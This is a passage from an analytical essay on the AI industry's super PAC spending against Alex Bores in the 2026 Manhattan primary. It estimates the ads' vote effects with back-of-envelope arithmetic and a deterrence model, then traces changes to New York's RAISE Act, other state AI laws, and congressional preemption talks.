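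This fits the Bores campaign's claim, based on its internal polling, that criticism had helped him. Federal law requires a super PAC to name itself in its advertisements, but not its donors, and the name "Think Big" gives no hint of who they are. Voters who saw only the advertisements therefore didn't know who was behind them. Those who also followed the news learned that AI investors were paying, and may have been inclined to resent it. In the NBC News poll, 84 per cent agreed that the very rich and powerful are above the law and look out for each other. But disclosure could also hurt Bores once Lasher had started talking about Anthropic.

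### What carries over to a crowded primary

Most of this research concerns general elections, in which people usually vote for their party whatever an advertisement tells them. Primary voters can't choose by party, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns do matter in primaries, according to Pacific Standard. Sparks (2015) argues in *All in the Family*, a thesis on attacks within a party, that voters lose their usual guide to judging an attack when the candidates share a party. NY-12 also had eight candidates, several of them little known, and about a third of voters were undecided in mid-May. An advertisement probably had more influence there than in a presidential election.

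In experiments conducted in 2016, Coppock and his co-authors found that primary advertisements moved opinion slightly less than general election ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. During the primaries, they asked people how they would vote in November, which shows little about how a Democrat would choose between two assemblymen in a primary.

In a crowded field, an attack also drives some voters to candidates who can't win. If an attack on Bores sent voters to Schlossberg or Conway, it reduced his total without adding to Lasher's, so each voter it persuaded hurt his chances less than in a two-person race. But the same advertisement can make an obscure candidate better known. Alexander Coppock, quoted in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), called name recognition "extremely important". He was talking about candidates' own advertisements, but in the autumn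 of 2025 Bores needed recognition more than most candidates.

### The arithmetic for Manhattan

Bores lost to Lasher by 4,303 votes, with roughly 108,000 people voting. To account for that margin, the effective altruism messages would have had to drive away 2,152 voters, about 2 per cent of the total, if all of them went to Lasher. If they instead split among Bores's rivals in proportion to the final result, about 60 per cent would have gone to Lasher. Each lost voter would then have moved the margin by 1.6 votes on average, and the messages would have had to drive away about 2,700 people, or 2.5 per cent.

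If those voters instead split among his rivals in proportion to the final result, about 60 per cent went to Lasher. Each voter then changed the margin by 1.6 votes on average, so the messages had to sway about 2,700 people, or 2.5 per cent.

Rethink Priorities' lenient estimate is that at most 2 per cent of Americans know what effective altruism is. If the same share of Manhattan's primary voters understood the term, all of them would have had to switch from Bores to Lasher because of it for the label to have moved 2 per cent of the electorate. That is implausible, since most people who know the movement like it. Even if 10 per cent of voters understood the term, one in five of that group would have had to switch.

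A voter could react to Bankman-Fried or to the word "doomer" without knowing anything about the movement, so advertising experiments are a fairer comparison. If every primary voter had seen an effective altruism message and it had the average effect from 2016, 0.7 percentage points, Bores would have lost about 750 votes. If all of those votes had gone to Lasher, the margin would have moved by about 1,500, roughly a third of what was needed to change the outcome.

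In practice, many voters would have missed the message or thrown the mailer away. The table shows how large the effect had to be among those who noticed the message.

| Share of voters who noticed | Points Bores had to lose among them, if all went to Lasher | If they spread among his rivals | First figure compared with the 2016 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3 times |
| Half | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6 times |
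| A quarter | 8.0 | 10.0 | 11 times |
| A tenth | 20.0 | 25.0 | 29 times |

The top row is possible, since the true average effect in 2016 could have been as high as 2.1 points, and the effect may be two or three times as large in a primary. But that row also requires every voter to have noticed the message and remembered it until June. Even a quarter of voters is a higher guess than the known spending justifies, and in that case the messages would have had to drive away more than a fifth of the Bores supporters who saw them.

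Repetition could change the figures somewhat, because some people received more than one mailer and may also have read Vlasto's accusations in the news. Think Big may have better evidence that it hasn't published. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) describe an archive of randomised tests that campaigns ran on their own advertisements through the company Swayable, whose data covered candidates in 20 of the 36 closest House races of 2022. If Think Big ran such tests, its switch in January from effective altruism to Palantir suggests that the Palantir message did better.

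By the same arithmetic, the attacks as a whole could have caused Bores's defeat even if almost nobody who saw them cared about effective altruism. Most of Leading the Future's spending against him came in the last five weeks, when voters were still deciding and an effect had little time to fade. A two-point loss is a lot to expect from one obscure charge, but a campaign that shows most of the electorate several advertisements could cause one.

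## Did the charge, or the money behind it, move lawmakers?

Even if Leading the Future's $8 million changed no votes in Manhattan, legislators elsewhere could have watched the campaign and decided not to regulate AI. Adam Kovacevich, the trade group founder, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

The campaign could have affected lawmakers through persuasion, deterrence or backlash. Persuasion would mean that they believed the charge and came to see AI safety bills as a project of effective altruists. Deterrence would mean that they still liked the bills but feared the super PAC would attack them next. Backlash would mean that the industry's spending annoyed voters so much that politicians gained by defying it. Only persuasion depends on the effective altruism charge, because a super PAC can frighten a legislator with any damaging message.

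### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a legislator sponsors a bill only if its benefit to them, B, is greater than the chance of becoming a target, p, times the expected cost of being one, C:

B > p × C

The benefit includes whatever good the legislator thinks the bill would do, along with any publicity and donations. B and C are easier to compare if both are measured in percentage points of the legislator's chance of winning the next election. Say the legislator would give up two points to see the bill pass, and an expensive campaign against them would lower their chance of winning by 20 points. Sponsoring the bill is then worth it as long as the chance of becoming a target is below 2/20, or 10 per cent.

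*Politico*'s feature on the Bores campaign mentions a group of about 20 state legislators who specialise in technology and keep in regular touch. If all 20 planned to sponsor safety bills and a super PAC was going to attack one of them at random, each would face a 5 per cent chance of attack and an expected loss of one point, and all 20 would go ahead. If it was going to attack four, the expected loss would rise to four points and all 20 would hold back, including the 16 it would not have attacked. The table shows these cases and two others, all with made-up numbers.

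| Situation | B | p | C | p × C | Sponsor the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC attacks one sponsor in 20 | 2 | 5% | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| It attacks four in 20 | 2 | 20% | 20 | 4 | No |
| It attacks four, but allies' money and friendly press undo most of the damage | 2 | 20% | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| It attacks one, but colleagues now regard the bill as a fringe project | 0.5 | 5% | 20 | 1 | No |

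A backlash against the attacks reduces the political harm a legislator expects from sponsoring a bill, and the Public First network was trying to do the same when it spent money to support Bores. If the charge persuades colleagues that a bill is cranky, its sponsor has less to gain, since the bill is less likely to pass and sponsoring it earns less credit. The charge and the money could therefore reinforce each other, because a legislator who expects to gain little from a bill will give it up under a smaller threat.

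Legislators act on their own estimates of p and C, which may be wrong. Bores's defeat could frighten people even if the attacks gained him votes. If he had won by 1 per cent instead of losing by 4, many would have concluded that the industry's money was useless. Attack advertisements are also unpleasant for their targets, whatever their effect on the result.

The threat costs less to carry out in a state race than Bores's case suggests. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million by October 2026. That would pay for about 17 campaigns on the scale of the one in Manhattan, or for 280 at $500,000 each, which would far exceed the other spending in most state legislative races.

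The model leaves out an important option for legislators, who can weaken a bill until the industry stops objecting and so lower p without giving up all of B.

### How the RAISE Act changed

The RAISE Act is the best place to look for an effect on lawmakers, because Governor Hochul was still deciding what to do with it when Think Big released its first advertisement. Lobbying against the act had begun months earlier. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October 2025 that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year. The network hired lobbyists in Albany and ran Google advertisements against the act that appeared more than six million times. It argued that the act would hurt start-ups and cost the state technology jobs. Andrew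 Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that opponents' texts and advertisements claimed it would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

Hochul sent the sponsors her rewrite on 9 December, in the same week as Think Big's advertisement. After ten days of bargaining she signed the legislature's text, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it in the new year. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

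| Provision | Legislature's text, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | More than $100m spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500m in annual revenue | At least $500m in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When a developer must report stolen model weights | If the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Only if it leads to death or injury | Only if it leads to death or injury |
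| Deaths or serious injuries that define the worst harms | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Separate rule for models distilled from a frontier model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $10m, then $30m | $1m | $1m, then $3m |

The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and developers must also report when they reasonably believe one has occurred. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors also won stricter wording for safety plans and a new oversight office. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and has broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks. Large developers must send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

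The most serious loss was early warning. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the state should ideally hear of a theft before anyone uses the model to hurt people. Gounardes's office had written the June text with that in mind, but the amended law lets a developer wait to report until somebody dies or is injured. The one remaining exception is for a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

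The San Francisco Public Press calls the New York and California laws nearly indistinguishable in their effect. This slightly overstates the similarity, given New York's shorter deadline and the powers of its new office. The Tarbell Center, a fellowship programme that effective altruist donors help to fund, supported the reporting with a grant, but readers can check the changes it describes in the legislative text.

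### Did the super PAC frighten Hochul?

Some people involved thought the super PAC had influenced Hochul. One source who had seen her rewrite told Transformer, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Bores suspected the same. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* repeats his remark to *Rolling Stone* that the attack on him was "a message to the governor", who was up for re-election in 2026 and might wonder if she was next. Hochul's spokesperson replied that she judges all legislation on its merits. Neither Bores nor the anonymous source could know her motives directly, and Bores had an interest in blaming his opponents.

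The dates make it doubtful that the advertisement mattered much. By early October, two months before it appeared and six weeks before Leading the Future named Bores as a target, people following the bill already expected Hochul to sign it and worried that she would weaken it first. California had just enacted SB 53, which gave her an existing text that the industry could accept. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC argued that matching California would "help create a de facto national standard". Hochul's own reason, given in her signing memo, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reasonable ground for amending a bill, but it doesn't explain cutting the fines by 90 per cent.

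Ordinary fundraising is another possible explanation. The American Prospect's sources suggested that Hochul left the bill on her desk for months so that she could raise as much money as possible from both sides, and the bill's opponents included some very rich people. But this explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because sources told Transformer that her proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC had been asking for and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language. She may have gone further because she feared a super PAC, was in a hurry, or wanted to start the bargaining from a low offer.

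Gounardes is the best witness, because he took part in the negotiations. He told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community", meaning venture capitalists, and described Andreessen Horowitz and the industry groups as working like a tag team. He was talking about the whole campaign of advertising and text messages and didn't single out Think Big's advertisement. Industry pressure very likely helped to weaken the act, but it is unclear how much of that pressure came from the super PAC.

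None of the people involved has publicly attributed any change in the bill to the effective altruism charge. Kovacevich's group, Chamber of Progress, told Hochul in a letter that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". Other opponents talked about jobs and start-ups. Think Big's advertisement showed the headline about effective altruists at Hochul's own fundraiser, which may have embarrassed her. But it came out when she or her staff must already have been drafting the rewrite, and over the next ten days she made concessions to Bores and Gounardes. If she had been anxious to distance herself from effective altruists, she would more likely have hardened her position.

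A version of the charge might still appear in court. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm DWT, speculates that the government could call the act's disclosure rules "compelled speech" that forces developers to adopt a state's "ideological" safety standards. No one had yet brought such a case.

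### What frightened legislators said

Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, expressed fear most clearly. She told *Politico* that "a bunch of us" were watching Bores's race. "It's terrifying," she said. "We're all pretty nervous." She and her colleagues in the group of about 20 compare notes on the industry's newest attacks and on the wording of bills.

Priestley was describing her own feelings under her own name, so there is little reason to doubt that she was afraid. But she said the pressure had made the group more willing to help one another, and she was running for the Vermont Senate at the time. In the model's terms, she thought p × C had risen but still judged B to be larger. The previous September, when the super PACs were new, she and Fiefia had told Jenkins that America would win on AI by earning public trust, "not by steamrolling statehouses". Nothing she told *Politico* suggests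 that she had backed down since then.

The testimony from Washington is much weaker. In April 2026 the essayist who had raised money for Bores wrote that, according to friends who worked on AI policy there, the super PAC was scaring officials away from AI safety positions. The essayist named neither the friends nor any member of Congress, and was asking readers for donations at the time. The claim is still plausible, because cautious advisers tell politicians to avoid rich enemies, and a member who took that advice would have no reason to announce it.

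Asking legislators whether they are scared is generally unreliable because reporters interview those who kept sponsoring bills and don't hear about those who quietly dropped the idea. What legislatures did is therefore better evidence than what their members said, although it also has gaps.

### What the states passed and dropped

Leading the Future named Illinois as one of the first four states where it would work. In late May 2026, at the height of the fight over Bores, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a frontier AI law stronger than New York's. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, less than two weeks after Bores lost. The law copies most of the New York and California laws, but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, much like the requirement Bores had given up. No House members and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty,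 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois vote is evidence against the persuasion theory. The Secure AI Project, run by Nick Beckstead, backed Fiefia's bill in Utah and also helped shape the Illinois bill. The group had the same link to effective altruism in both states, yet hardly any Illinois legislator voted no. Perhaps few of them had heard about the link, in which case it harms a bill only if someone with influence makes an issue of it.

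Illinois is weaker evidence about deterrence because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes a "sudden change of heart" at OpenAI, which now favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws add up to a national standard. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected to the audits. But a super PAC whose largest donors include OpenAI's president was unlikely to target legislators for a bill that OpenAI had endorsed, so the sponsors could reasonably have put the probability of being targeted close to zero.

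Lawmakers in other states showed some signs of caution. After twice failing to pass a broad AI law, Connecticut passed a narrower one in 2026, covering frontier developers, chatbots and the safety of young people, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The legislature may have narrowed the bill because it feared a super PAC, or because the broad version had already failed twice. In Florida, an "AI Bill of Rights" on subjects such as parental consent passed the Senate by 35 votes to 2 and then died in the House, according to the AI Law Wiki. Utah's HB 286 died after the White House objected to it. Florida and Utah were both Republican states, and a Republican legislator had more to fear that year from Donald Trump than from Josh Vlasto.

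New York's state senators don't seem to have been intimidated. They passed a separate bill on discrimination by automated systems, which includes independent audits, and sent it to the Assembly in June, the month of the primary.

By the middle of 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal preemption efforts may have reduced the number of states acting but had not dramatically reduced the number of laws. The drop could mean that lawmakers were deterred, but most of these laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and ten of the states that had passed nothing were still in session.

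### Congress and preemption

Fairshake's 2024 campaign is an encouraging precedent for Leading the Future, since Congress afterwards passed a major stablecoin bill that the crypto industry wanted. Adam Billen of Encode AI told *Politico* that Fairshake had "scared all Democrats into submission". If Leading the Future had had the same effect, more Democrats should have been willing to accept preemption on the industry's terms.

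A few lawmakers were willing to bargain over preemption of state AI laws. On 4 June 2026, less than three weeks before the Manhattan primary, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

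In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing" (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that overriding state laws would be the foundation of anything Republicans did. The two positions leave room for a deal in which Congress overrides the states but regulates developers itself.

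By September the proposed terms of such a deal had become stricter. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report. This blocking power is stronger than anything in the signed RAISE Act and resembles the ban that Hochul had removed. Its inclusion suggests that senators had not come to regard such ideas as the mark of a doomer. Brad Carson of Public First gave CNBC a better explanation for the growing interest in Congress, saying that powerful new models had alarmed people in both parties. However, late that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the midterms.

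No member of Congress appears to have repeated the effective altruism charge against Bores or his bill. Scalise complained that state laws are "hurting innovation", an argument Leading the Future also makes, separately from its claims about people's beliefs. Members and their staff may say other things in private, but if the charge had caught on, a Republican defending preemption would have had good reason to use it in public.

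### Members who faced demands to refuse the money

The clearest sign of backlash is that politicians had to explain the industry's support. In April 2026 a coalition of watchdog and child-safety groups asked Democrats endorsed by Leading the Future to disavow it. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) names five members of the House: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The letter describes Leading the Future's donors as Trump's allies, an attack designed for Democratic primaries, much like Think Big's line about ICE.

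None of the five seems to have done what was asked in the following month. In May the super PAC endorsed Val Hoyle of Oregon and two other Democrats. *Transformer*'s *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that Hoyle first said AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", while her spokesman stressed that she had not sought the endorsement. *Transformer* remarked that she would have been the first to distance herself from the group in public. Soon after the reporter contacted Leading the Future for comment, however, Hoyle's office sent a new statement, then several revisions of it. In the last one, her office said the group had endorsed her because it was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation" and that Democrats couldn't ignore the industry.

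This is the closest thing on record to a member of Congress changing her public statements under the influence of AI money. It isn't known whether anyone at Leading the Future spoke to Hoyle between the two statements. Her case also doesn't look much like Bores's, since Think Big had spent $292,419 on advertisements supporting her, and she may have been more worried about offending a supporter than about making an enemy. Her policy position hardly changed. She had called an earlier attempt at preemption a "Big Tech backroom deal", and her new statement asked for federal rules that protect workers and consumers.

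Other politicians, including Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, signed a pledge to reject support from the super PAC Leading the Future. The activists at QuitGPT organised the pledge, and more than 50 groups backed it. Members whom the super PAC would never have supported gave up little by signing, so the pledge mostly shows that defying the AI industry had become good publicity. Tom Perriello, a Democratic candidate in Virginia, went further. He wrote in a statement accompanying his signature that AI's "true architects" were begging policymakers to "take existential and other risks seriously", which suggests he did not fear being called a "doomer".

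The backlash against AI money also affected the other side. Opponents attacked Valerie Foushee and Scott Wiener over their support from Public First, just as Lasher attacked Bores over Anthropic. Voters who resent AI money may not distinguish between the companies that provide it.

### The quiet general election

According to Sledge's analysis of federal filings and independent race ratings, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct midterm spending had gone to contested general election races by late October 2026. Leading the Future had spent modestly since the primaries, and mostly in safe seats. The legislators it most needed to frighten had therefore seen one very expensive attack, on a Democrat in Manhattan, and few others.

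Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that "no one asked for". If he is right, a visible contribution from the industry had become a liability in a close race. But hostility to the industry can't be the whole reason, because the 5 per cent covers both networks, and Public First had the more popular position. Public First may have lacked money. Its three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them at the end of June, judging by the figures Axios reported, though its parent nonprofit could send them more.

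Leading the Future held $31.5 million at the end of June. According to Curi, Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation in September under pressure from technology workers. That may have left the group with less to spend that autumn than the June figure suggests. Its nonprofit arm was also paying for issue advertisements about data centres, which don't count as direct spending on candidates.

A lobby that wants favours from both parties has another reason to avoid close general elections. Spending against a Democrat in a safe-seat primary annoys one politician and their friends, since the party keeps the seat anyway, but doing so in a contested November race annoys every Democrat who hopes to run the next House. Helping safe incumbents gives less offence and, as with Fairshake, produces a high win rate. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by early July, of whom 25 had won their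 primaries and two had yet to face voters.

The percentage is also low partly because the two networks had spent so much on the primaries, above all on Bores's, that even a sizeable sum in the autumn would have been a small share of the total. In addition, Sledge's count stopped five days before the election.

In October, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. One was Jimmy Gomez, among the five Democrats who had received the coalition's letter in April. The sum was small, but it gave incumbents a reason to fear siding with the industry as well as opposing it.
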